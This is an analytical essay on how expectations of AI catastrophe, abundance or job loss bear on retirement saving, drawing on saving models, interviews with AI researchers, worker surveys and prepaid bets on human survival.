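If a person gives a 50% chance of AI catastrophe within ten years, how much she should spend depends on what she expects after that. If she thinks the hazard will continue at the same rate, she has only a 6% chance of living through all 40 years and should spend nearly three times the normal amount. If she thinks humanity will be safe after surviving the decade, she should spend less than twice the normal amount. A 50% chance spread over the full 40 years would justify spending only about $34,400. People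 rarely say what they expect after the period their estimate covers, even though it affects how much they should spend.

A 10% or 20% probability of catastrophe should barely change how much anyone saves. At 10% within a decade, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, first-year spending would rise to about $30,500 even if the yearly risk never fell. At 50%, the top of the middle range, the effect is noticeable. Only a high probability of catastrophe soon would justify a step as drastic as emptying a pension.

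*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simpler rule. People estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would save in a normal world. The rule counts good outcomes as well as bad ones, on the view that savings may be useless in both. If we apply it to extinction alone, someone with a 50% chance of survival would save half the normal amount, whereas the logarithmic model gives two-thirds. At a 10% chance of survival, the rule gives a tenth and the model nearly a fifth. The post acknowledges that a fuller calculation might support saving somewhat more.

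### How much people fear being poor

The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion, written γ, for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. The logarithm corresponds to γ = 1. For other values, the share saved becomes

*s* = *S*^(1/γ) / (1 + *S*^(1/γ)).

With γ = 4, a person with a 50% chance of survival saves 46%, and a person with a 10% chance saves 36%. With γ = 0.5, the same two people save 20% and 1%. Economists who model AI don't agree on the value of γ. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, sets it at 1, and Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, sets it at 4.

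At γ = 4, even Bloom's professor, with a 1% chance of survival, should save 24% of his money. Reaching old age with almost nothing would be so awful that he would give up a lot of spending now to avoid it, however unlikely he thought it was. A large college fund would then be weaker evidence than it seems that he doesn't believe his stated probability. But this holds only if he has no other provision for old age. A state pension or a house would protect him from destitution, so he would have much less reason to save.

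### Matching, tax and heirs

The rules of real retirement accounts can matter more to a saving decision than a mid-range probability of catastrophe. Many American employers add money when an employee contributes. If a worker puts in $1,000 and her employer matches it in full, she could in principle withdraw the money early, pay a 10% penalty, and still have $1,800 before income tax. Ben, who expected to inherit a house, had no reason to save if he put the chance of catastrophe above 33%. A full match would raise that cutoff to about 67%. Some employers let workers keep the match only after several years, so someone who expects catastrophe very soon might gain nothing from it.

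Tax relief and early access to the money are also reasons to save. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (jefftk, 2024), a blog post, addresses people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect AI to make them either rich or dead. It compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), an American workplace plan in which investments grow free of tax. Savers can withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty by first moving them to another type of account, and after five years they have ways to withdraw the gains too. Some of these routes require the employer's permission or a change of job. The plan also protects money from many creditors, but jefftk doesn't recommend it for money needed soon.

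Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar point in *AI Practical Advice for the Worried*. He estimates that someone who empties an account in an emergency would lose 10% of the money, pay the tax due and wait about a week, and he thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after not very many years. This is a reason to choose a retirement account over an ordinary one, but a weaker reason to save at all, since someone who wants to spend the money on a trip next summer gets no tax relief on the trip.

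Parents who die early can leave their savings to their children, but extinction would kill them too. In Growiec and Prettner's model of a family whose size stays constant, the discount rate equals the hazard of extinction and doesn't depend on the ordinary death rate. Parents should therefore be more patient than childless people in general, but a rise in the hazard makes them less patient too. Growiec and Prettner think this also weakens the incentive to pay for prevention.

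People who advise continuing to save often point out that spending too much and living to 90 may mean decades of poverty, which is much worse than missing some holidays and dying at 50. *Rational retirement plans* uses this to argue that short timelines justify smaller savings, not none. Public pensions may not remove the risk. Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) notes that US officials expect the main Social Security fund to run out in 2032, which would cut benefits by 22% unless Congress acts. The argument for continuing to save is sound, but the logarithmic model already includes it. The model never recommends saving nothing, because the last remaining dollar of savings is always the most valuable. Someone who uses the model to calculate the right amount and then adds more because poverty is worse than waste is counting the same consideration twice.

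### Extinction, abundance and lost wages

The only outcomes considered so far are extinction and an ordinary old age. AI might also make everyone rich, or leave people alive without wages.

In January 2026, Elon Musk said on a podcast not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" because "it won't matter". He expected AI and robots to end scarcity, so that everyone could have whatever they wanted without savings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He made the remark conditional on the podcast's predictions coming true (RNZ, 2026, *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?*). In September he called an age of abundance the most likely outcome (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*).

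A worker who believes Musk's prediction of abundance and one who expects to be dead by 2036 may both stop paying into their pensions, because neither expects to get much good from the money. Canceled contributions alone therefore don't show which outcome a worker expects. Continued saving doesn't prove that someone secretly expects to survive AI either, since it might equally mean that they doubt the abundance will come.

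In *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, the economist Schrager (2026) considers several scenarios. If AI resembles railroads or electricity, growth will not be fast enough to replace savings. If it cures cancer, people will live longer and have more retirement to pay for, and the wages of human carers will probably rise. If it disappoints, share prices may fall and stay low for years. She allows that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says that this possibility should not guide anyone's retirement plans. That advice is nearly correct for someone who puts extinction at 1%, but someone who puts it at 50% would have to ignore their own estimate to follow it.

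Her scenarios are more damaging to Musk's forecast of abundance, because a rich economy does not guarantee that a particular retiree will be rich. Experts quoted in *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (International Business Times UK, 2026) made the same objection when he repeated the claim in November. Varghese's *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (2026) argues that wages and large bills matter more to a household than cheaper services. Abundance could also come too late. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed with Musk in July but said he would change the timeline. If abundance arrives in 2060, someone who retires in 2045 still has to pay for 15 years of retirement. Musk himself would not run short of money if he were wrong, because the flotation of SpaceX made him the world's first trillionaire (Rogelberg, 2026).

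Some people see abundance as a reason to save more because investments might grow enormously, but this reasoning holds only for people with γ below 1, for whom extra money loses value more slowly as they get richer. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* gives the example of $1,000 today becoming $1 million by 2040, though it questions whether capital will still be worth anything. The size of the return makes no difference to a logarithmic saver with no other income. Multiplying her savings by a thousand adds the same amount to her satisfaction whether she saved a lot or a little, so she has no reason to change the share of income she saves. With γ = 4, she should save less, because a tiny sum would grow to be enough.

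A future without wages gives a stronger reason to save. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* says that in every standard economic model of automation, workers' share of income falls toward zero if automation goes far enough, though some commentators dispute the argument. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to bring ever-growing inequality, with the gains going to patient investors and their descendants. Shares acquired beforehand would provide an income in such a world, where people who had relied on their jobs might have none.

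Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues from diminishing returns, using the formula *Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b*, in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labor *L* and capital *K*. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If *a* is 0.6 and AI workers multiply the supply of labor by 100 while technology and capital stay the same, the wage falls by about 84%. But AI would probably also improve technology and increase investment, both of which raise wages, so the argument depends on labor growing much faster than technology and capital. Epoch AI calls the argument plausible but not airtight.

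In Maresca's model, households save more in response to the prospect of AI taking over all human work. When that happens, the income from the work goes to households according to their wealth at the time. In his main case, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more of the AI labor. Everyone therefore saves to get ahead, but nobody succeeds because everyone else is doing the same. The model leaves out extinction, so it doesn't show how that risk would affect saving.

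Chen's model includes both the risk of extinction and the risk that people survive but the typical household becomes poorer. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the model and most of the paper, and admits in a preface that one proposition is wrong, though the figures below do not depend on it. In the model, a sudden AI breakthrough that does not kill everyone raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. With γ = 4, an extra dollar would then be worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, which gives it a reason to save more beforehand. More than 68% of breakthroughs would have to cause extinction to cancel that reason. With logarithmic satisfaction, 25% would be enough.

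Suppose a worker earns $100,000 now and expects to earn $50,000 in a later period of part-time work. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, and her savings earn no interest. If she loses her later wages, she lives entirely on her savings, and if there is abundance, they add nothing to her life.

| What she expects | Amount she should save |
|---|---|
| An ordinary future for certain | $25,000 |
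| 20% extinction, 80% ordinary | $16,700 |
| 20% extinction, 20% lost wages, 60% ordinary | $29,800 |
| 20% extinction, 20% lost wages, 20% abundance, 40% ordinary | $25,000 |

In the last case, she thinks AI will probably transform the world, but she should still save $25,000, exactly as much as someone who expects AI to have no effect. That amount, in thousands of dollars, is the *s* that solves 1/(100 − *s*) = 0.4/(50 + *s*) + 0.2/*s*. The chances of extinction and abundance reduce the value of saving, but the risk of having no income offsets that reduction.

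On its own, a 20% chance of extinction (a middle estimate) cuts her saving by a third but raises her current spending by only 11%, as it would for the woman with $100,000. Her saving changes by a larger percentage because her later wages already cover part of her old age. The figures also depend heavily on what she would live on without a job. If the government paid her $20,000 in that future, the amount in the last row would fall from $25,000 to about $15,300. People with the same p(doom) can therefore reasonably make different choices if they disagree about whether governments would support people without work.

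### Saving for the worlds in which one lives

Annapurna posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. One reader replied that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them. In the two-period model, a person with a 20% chance of survival should save about 17% of her wealth, a third of what she would save if certain to live. The reply is therefore a good reason to save something, but not to save as much as if there were no danger.

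The reply is completely right for some decisions. Once a selfish investor has set money aside, her choice between shares and bonds matters only if she survives to use the money. The chance of extinction reduces the value of both options equally, so she should choose as if survival were certain. Someone who thinks extinction is likely can therefore choose a pension fund carefully without being inconsistent, though how much she should save is a separate question.

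Mowshowitz thinks that AGI built reasonably soon would very likely wipe out everything of value, but he still recommends saving most, though not all, of the normal amount. If extinction were the only consideration, the two-period model would support saving most of the normal amount up to an extinction probability of about two-thirds. He also argues that the dates are uncertain and that money could be useful in strange futures, where it might help someone influence events. These reasons apply even to people who don't expect to need a conventional retirement.

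Someone who expects a catastrophe soon can also postpone saving and try to catch up if it doesn't happen. Suppose a 35-year-old plans to save $10,000 a year for 30 years. If she stops for two years and the world survives, she can reach the same total, ignoring interest, by saving about $10,700 a year for the remaining 28. A 63-year-old who paused for two years might have no time to catch up. The 35-year-old's plan also assumes that she will still have a salary at 37. If she thinks AI could take her job before it threatens her life, she has a reason to save now even if she trusts her own forecast.

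## What people do with their savings

Nate Soares said in October 2026 that he had not paid into his 401(k) for about a decade, but he has not emptied the account, which he opened as an engineer at Google, Gioino reports. He puts humanity's chance of lasting another ten years below 50%. Under the two-period model, someone who puts that chance at 50% would keep a third of their wealth for later. If his old balance already amounts to a third of his wealth, he can stop contributing and still roughly follow the model.

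Soares's ten years without 401(k) contributions are weaker evidence of his beliefs about AI than the headline implies. He left Google in 2014, and American workers can't keep contributing to a former employer's 401(k), so those contributions would have stopped even if he had thought AI harmless. His statement that he isn't saving is stronger evidence, because he could have opened another account. But he had also moved to a nonprofit, and engineers who do that usually take a pay cut, which leaves them less to save. Without knowing what he earned, an observer can't tell how much of the change in his saving was due to his forecast.

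Soares probably didn't stop saving for show. He stopped around 2016, years before he co-wrote a 2025 book about extinction, and few people cared then what he did with his money. But the only evidence for the date and the reason is his own account, given long afterwards. His decision is also hard to compare with the probability he stated in 2026, because he presumably expected humanity to have more time when he made it, and a later catastrophe would justify a smaller change in saving.

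Soares had given much the same account a year earlier. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article (Wong, 2025), reported that he was not putting money into his 401(k) because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason, but he also expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement money. That second reason would apply even in a good future, and *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* uses it to recommend taking a family trip to Italy now. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% could follow that advice, so Hendrycks's attitude to retirement saving is weaker evidence that he fears extinction than Soares's is.

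### Spending it down

Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and published AI 2027, an online scenario in which AI wipes out humanity with lethal chemicals by 2035 on one path. Rob Price interviewed him in 2025 for Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, an article about people in technology who had rearranged their lives because of AI. A Chinese translation, Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), reached new readers in October 2026, but its cases date from 2025.

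Kokotajlo told Price that he had a lot of money, much of it from equity, and planned to spend it down year by year. That roughly matches the model's recommendation for someone who expects a high hazard to continue, though at 28 most people are still building up savings. Like Soares, he changed his habits before he had a large audience. He also risked less than most people would, because if he was wrong, his equity could support him for some time and he was young enough to start saving again. The scenario describes a possible catastrophe but doesn't give Kokotajlo's own probability for it, so an observer can't use it to judge whether he cut his saving by the right amount.

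He added that he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same. One of them, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, publicly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had stopped saving for retirement because he thought AGI was close. He found it hard to picture his money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would look so different. As Huxiu reports his reasoning, he doesn't mention anyone dying, so it would be a mistake to count him as a pessimist who acts on his beliefs unless he has said elsewhere that he expects a catastrophe.

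Aella, a sex worker and researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area with a large online following, expects AI to kill everyone. She told Price that she was gradually spending her savings, exercising less and trying hard drugs she would once have avoided. She was also freezing a large number of eggs, which she said she was doing for fun. Most people who knew only about the eggs would assume she planned to have children later, and would misjudge her forecast.

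Price was looking for people whose lives had changed, so he had little reason to write about a researcher who worries about AI but still pays 10% of her salary into a pension. He could have found his cases whether one in a hundred worried researchers had stopped saving or half of them had. The interviews therefore show that some pessimists act on their forecasts with their own money, but they can't show how many do.

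Some of the people he met had drawn the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to transform the economy about as soon as Bricken does, but they are trying to accumulate money because they expect to live in a world where it will be harder to earn. A cryptocurrency writer known as Redphone said people had only a few years left to succeed financially, and that families who failed might become a kind of peasantry under the owners of AI. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI startup and came to the United States from Pakistan at age five, saw the next few years as his last chance to build wealth that his children could inherit.

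### Private shelters

Price also interviewed an AI researcher he called Henry, who works at a small safety-focused laboratory in the Bay Area. Henry gave about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence within a few years. Such a threat might not end in extinction, so his p(doom) could be well below 50%.

Henry was building a shelter against a pathogen that an AI might design or help design. He started with a positive-pressure tent of the kind used to grow plants. A fan pushes air in through a stack of professional-grade filters, which keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps rather than in. He planned to stock the shelter with three years of food and expected to pay less than $10,000 in all. According to Huxiu's summary, he later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

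He asked Price not to use his real name because people look down on "preppers", especially if the disaster never comes, so he probably didn't build the tent for attention. But the tent is poor evidence that his p(doom) is as high as 50%. Like the remote shelter of the man worth $20 million, it is cheap enough that someone with a low p(doom) could reasonably build it.

Henry's preparations are better evidence of the kind of catastrophe he had in mind than of how likely he thought it was. He was preparing for one that a family could survive by staying indoors, whereas Kokotajlo's spending makes most sense if the catastrophe leaves no future to save for. Two people who both say 50% could therefore consistently do opposite things, one storing three years of food and the other spending their savings.

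Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm, worries that AI could speed up research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. His company, Fonix, sells ready-made shelters for $39,000 and has taken advance orders. The orders show that some customers are willing to pay for protection, but a customer may fear an ordinary pandemic and have no opinion about AI.

Others have wanted shelters for protection from people. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) describe how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, talked in 2023 about a bunker for the company's researchers because he thought governments would badly want the technology once it existed. A colleague who heard him told the journalist Karen Hao that Sutskever was among those who thought AGI would bring about "a rapture". That suggests he expected something enormous to happen, but a plan to hide scientists from foreign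 powers doesn't clearly show whether he expected humanity to die out.

### Short timelines and a pension

Many people who worry about AI say they still save, though often with some adjustment. One man in an online discussion guessed that the chance of doom was 20%, without defining doom or giving a date, and was still paying into his pension. Another person sought counseling when their forecast for powerful AI moved about twenty years closer within a few months. They kept saving for retirement but spent more freely and threw more parties. A third, aged 34 and already comfortably off, decided to save less than before and enjoy the extra money.

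These changes are about as large as expected, since a 20% chance of extinction barely lowers saving in the two-period model. People with middle estimates who keep saving are therefore acting consistently with those estimates, and critics have little reason to object to their posts.

Other posts are closer to what Soares and Kokotajlo reported. An Australian user regretted every dollar already in a pension after seeing a run of new AI models. An alignment researcher at a party in London in 2022 said that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is the closest thing to a report on a whole workplace, but it is secondhand and was written down from memory. Taking the minimum pension is also a much milder step than taking none.

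In November 2026, Annapurna asked on LessWrong whether anyone there had stopped saving. Two people replied early on, and neither had stopped. One argued that if AI is going to create a permanent underclass, people who see it coming have a reason to stay out of it, which is not a reason to save less. The other was being more careful with money than before, to get through a strange period if things went well, and thought it wouldn't matter much if they went badly. Elsewhere, a 41-year-old saver described part of his retirement money as insurance in case AI progress collapsed. *Rational retirement plans* adds that AGI might arrive and leave the world recognizable, as every earlier world-changing technology has.

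People can also stop saving for reasons unrelated to AI. In a reply to *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, one reader questioned why anyone should make sacrifices for a future self. The reader argued that, on some philosophical accounts of identity, the person who retires in forty years is so loosely connected to the present one that saving for them is like saving for a stranger. Someone who held that view and also had a high p(doom) might stop saving and give only AI as the reason.

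Forum posts are no more representative than magazine interviews. Users choose whether to reply, and someone who has spent their pension may not want to admit it to strangers who think it foolish. The posts do show that people who worry about AI often still have an ordinary pension, and that they can usually explain why.

### Workers who fear for their jobs

Larger surveys ask about AI and money, but few concern catastrophe. After Elon Musk said in January 2026 that saving for retirement would become irrelevant, a newsletter writer asked readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* (2026) reports that about 200 replied. Roughly 94% meant to stick to their savings plans, and 6% were happy to let AI take care of the future. Musk had promised abundance, so the 6% were probably optimistic about AI. *Just a few years into working*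 (Fore, 2026) reported in October that 51% of Gen Z feared AI would shrink their retirement savings. That figure came from TIAA, which sells retirement plans, and respondents were mainly worried about disruption to their careers.

The most careful American data come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Worker survey* (2026). The bank's economists added questions to a nationally representative internet survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. Among respondents with jobs, the share who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. Among workers with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%.

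Economists would normally expect workers who fear losing their jobs to AI to save more while they still have wages, just as the risk of lost wages raised the recommended saving of the worker on $100,000. But Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, found that these workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to say they expected to save a lower share of their earnings in the coming year. The comparison controlled for demographic, financial, geographic and employment differences, the year of the survey, and whether the person's saving rate had recently fallen. The last control matters because people who have had a run of bad luck may be gloomy about both their jobs and their savings.

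Chapleau and colleagues suspect that many of the worried workers were already short of money, or expected to be, and so could not save more even if they wanted to. The 2025 answers partly support this. In that survey, 41% of workers said they could not afford what they had bought the year before, and 35% of that group expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of everyone else. When the economists allowed for this difference, the effect of worrying about AI became slightly smaller and less certain. Workers who were only short of money were more likely to expect to save a smaller share than workers with neither problem, and the gap was nearly twice as large for workers who were also worried about AI.

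The 8-point average combines a larger gap in 2024 with a smaller one in 2025. In 2024, worried workers were roughly 15 points more likely than unworried workers to expect to save less. By the end of 2025, the gap had shrunk to about 5 points. Worried workers' expectations had stayed about the same, while workers who were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI had become 10 points more likely to expect to save less. These estimates are rough because worried workers made up only 5% of one sample and 10% of the other, which can't be many more than 200 people in total.

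The result rests on what workers said they expected to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The economists also defined the saving rate as the share of income that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend". A worker who prepared for losing her job to AI by moving money from a savings account into technology shares could therefore have counted as saving less.

In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found the pattern that the Boston economists had expected. They surveyed workers in Luxembourg about the risks they saw from AI and other advanced technologies, and measured saving by contributions to voluntary pension plans. Workers who saw more risk saved more, and the effect came mainly from those in less stable kinds of employment. To better judge whether perceived risk causes people to save more, the researchers used instrumental variables. This method relies on something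 that changes how much risk people perceive but affects their saving in no other way, and uses only the variation in perceived risk that comes from it.

The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. Voluntary pension contributions are money that workers have actually paid, and presumably could spare. The American question measured an expected fall in saving, which can be involuntary. Fear of losing a job may well lead workers with money left at the end of the month to save more, while those with nothing left expect things to get worse. Differences in wages and welfare between Luxembourg and the United States could also explain part of the gap.

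Both studies are about losing work. Workers who expect to be unemployed in 2035 have a reason to save for that year that those who expect to be dead by then lack, so neither result shows how people who fear extinction save. The American study is also a reason to be cautious about anecdotes, since a worker who saves less and worries about AI may be struggling with her grocery bills rather than acting on a forecast.

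### The missing comparison

No published survey appears to have asked the same people for their p(doom) and how much they save. Such a survey would not be hard to run. Field has already surveyed experts about their views of catastrophic risk and their technical knowledge, and could have added a question about pension contributions. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Worried respondents would not be hard to find either, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* showed.

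Such a survey would also need people with low estimates. Price interviewed one skeptic, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who distrusts sweeping predictions about AI and thinks that close-knit communities in the Bay Area talk themselves into extreme views. Thorstad said he had increased his saving because of uncertainty about AI. The contrast between him and Kokotajlo is weak evidence that people's savings follow their forecasts, because a salaried professor and a former OpenAI employee with valuable equity would probably handle their money differently even if they agreed about AI. A fair comparison would match people of similar age, pay and employer who disagree about the danger.

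Even a small survey could detect a big difference. If 90% of researchers with low estimates pay into a pension and 70% of those with high estimates do, surveying about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. The effect of middle estimates on saving would be much harder to detect, because it would be small compared with the effects of rent, children and parents' wealth.

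Respondents would have to say what they expected to happen and by when, since Bricken, Hendrycks and Soares might all give the same answer for different reasons. They would also need to say when they had last changed their contributions. Otherwise, someone who stopped contributing at 25 to repay a student loan and began to worry about AI at 30 would seem to have stopped because of AI. An AI company could also check what its employees said they saved by comparing their anonymous answers with payroll records.

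## Bets on human survival

A bet looks easier to interpret than a pension choice, because both sides have agreed on a definition of the event, a deadline and the odds. Caplan and Cowen have challenged pessimists about AI to bet on their forecasts.

An ordinary bet on extinction can't show whether someone believes her stated probability. Suppose a pessimist is offered a $100 bet, at odds of a thousand to one, that AI will kill everyone by 2030. She loses her $100 if she is wrong, and if she is right, nobody is alive to pay her the $100,000 and she isn't alive to spend it. She should refuse even if she is certain of extinction, so her refusal isn't evidence of what she believes.

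A pessimist who bets on human extinction cannot collect winnings after it happens, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money right away, and she pays back a larger sum if people are still alive on the agreed date.

### The terms of three bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around" on the Earth's surface, so he would collect even if they had permanently lost control of their future to machines. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that obeys them. If Yudkowsky dies before the debt is due, his main heir takes it on, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

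Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his lifetime donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he came to think that animal welfare was a better cause. In 2024 he looked for someone very worried about AI to bet with, so that he could give more to animal welfare later. Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports the campaign group PauseAI, agreed. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses.

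Colbourn had written that AGI was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom if it arrived was about 90%. While discussing the bet, he said the world was "maybe 60% doomed", without giving a date, and gave a 50% chance that he wouldn't have to repay because of doom. Grilo guessed the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Over the term of the bet, Colbourn's estimate was more than a million times Grilo's.

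Colbourn made another bet two years later. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world lasted until January 1, 2030. The bet uses the definition of survival that Yudkowsky accepted. Caplan liked these terms much better because he would double his money in under four years instead of nearly thirteen. He added that pessimists should too, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

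### What a pessimist has to believe

In each bet, the pessimist receives some money now and repays twice as much, after inflation, if the world survives. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe before repayment, *T* the number of years until then, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that the pessimist could get elsewhere. A debt of $2 due in *T* years is equivalent to 2/(1 + *r*)^*T* dollars today, and the pessimist has to pay it only with probability 1 − *p*. For each dollar received, the bet breaks even when

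1 = 2(1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*, or equivalently *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T*/2.

A pessimist with a higher *p* than this gains on average by accepting the bet. Grilo used a return of 5%, roughly what global shares have earned after inflation since 1900. The table also shows returns of 2% for a cautious saver and 10% for an ambitious investor.

| Bet | Years | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% | Break-even at 10% |
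|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 35% | 6% | Any probability |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | Under 4 | About 46% | About 40% | About 30% |

At a 5% return, Yudkowsky needed to put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only about 6%, or about half a percent a year, to gain from his bet. An observer who doesn't know what return he had in mind can't infer even that minimum, since the break-even probability falls from 35% at a 2% return to zero at 5.5%. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, given that nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

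Yudkowsky also warned readers not to treat the bet as a considered forecast. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck by betting on the outcome he feared most. He insisted that the announcement mention how strongly he preferred to lose.

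Colbourn's bets look more informative. A 40% probability in under four years is an annual hazard of about 13%, and few people with low or middle estimates would claim that. Colbourn's stated 50% is above the break-even probability, so accepting was consistent with his estimate. At Grilo's 5% return, Colbourn's expected gain was about €1,600, so small that a slightly lower estimate would have made it an expected loss.

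The optimist needs to judge how likely he is to be repaid. Grilo's €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 in shares by the time Colbourn had to pay €20,000, so he calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60% of the payment. Based on what he knew about Colbourn, he expected 90%, or €18,000, which was about €6,000 more than he would have had from the shares.

Grilo's 60% and Colbourn's 40% add up to 100% because both come from (1 + *r*)^*T*/2. The 2017 bet required more confidence from the optimist. At a 5% return, Caplan needed to be 94% confident that Yudkowsky or an heir would be alive and would pay. At a 1% return, 57% would have been enough. Caplan's acceptance is therefore only weak evidence that he thinks extinction is very unlikely, although he says so clearly in his writing.

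### Money that has to be paid back

The break-even formula assumes that the pessimist is free to spend the money. When Grilo announced the bet on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky objected that Colbourn would gain nothing financially if he had to set aside the money he would owe. At a 5% return, Colbourn would need to set aside about €16,700 in 2024 to be sure of having €20,000 at the end. He would then have received €10,000 for PauseAI but lost the use of €16,700, so he would have done better to give PauseAI €10,000 of his own, whether or not the world ended.

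Colbourn replied that he would see the locked money again if the world survived. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years, so he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term, and that money could back the bet without cutting his current spending. Yudkowsky did not answer Colbourn's last question, but Colbourn's reply is weak because someone with long-term savings can spend €10,000 of them instead of borrowing through the bet. He would be no worse off than the bettor if the world ended, and if it survived he would be about €12,000 poorer, counting lost returns, rather than €20,000 poorer.

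Colbourn had a further reason to keep his savings invested. He held cryptocurrency and stakes in startups, and he expected them to more than double in value by 2028, when he had to repay, if the world survived. His debt to Grilo would only double, so if he was right, he would profit from taking the money and leaving his own invested, even if the probability of extinction were zero. His acceptance could thus reflect optimism about cryptocurrency and startups as much as pessimism about AI.

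His views on donations make his acceptance even harder to interpret. He told Grilo that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If he meant this to hold even if the world reaches 2027 safely, he should have accepted the bet at any probability above about 5%. A campaigner who thinks early money is worth much more than later money could therefore rationally accept while putting the chance of extinction within four years at one in ten.

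Other commenters told Colbourn to borrow from a bank. One estimated that a four-year loan of $10,000 would cost about $15,000 to repay, well below what he had promised Grilo, and he would not have to repay a bank or Grilo if humanity went extinct. Colbourn said banks would not lend to him because, despite his assets, his only income was a small, irregular amount from renting out a property. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise and he might lose the collateral. He would have owed about €14,200 after the same period at a steady 10%, or about €16,700 at 15%. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, whereas the €20,000 is, so the bet was an expensive way to raise money even for someone who could not get a bank loan.

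The contracts that best protect the optimist lock up the pessimist's money, which leaves the pessimist little reason to bet and brings back Yudkowsky's objection. Several people wanted to make similar bets with Colbourn if he could guarantee payment. He considered offering a house in Manchester as security, but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. A commenter suggested a mortgage-backed loan instead, but warned that the law might treat the implied interest as usury and that forcing the sale of a house is difficult in many places. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bet is over, would tie up the money for years. A contract that runs automatically on a blockchain would have to hold far more cryptocurrency than the debt, in case the price collapsed.

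A later agreement avoided the language of gambling. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, describes giving $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch in return for Colbourn's promise of two gifts, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each gift only if more than a billion people are alive when it falls due, so the deed would also release him after some catastrophes short of extinction. At a 5% return, bruce must receive about three-quarters of the promised money to come out ahead, compared with 60% for Grilo. Splitting the repayment in two at least lets the lender find out early whether the borrower keeps his word. The template might make such promises easier to enforce, but bruce does not guarantee that it will.

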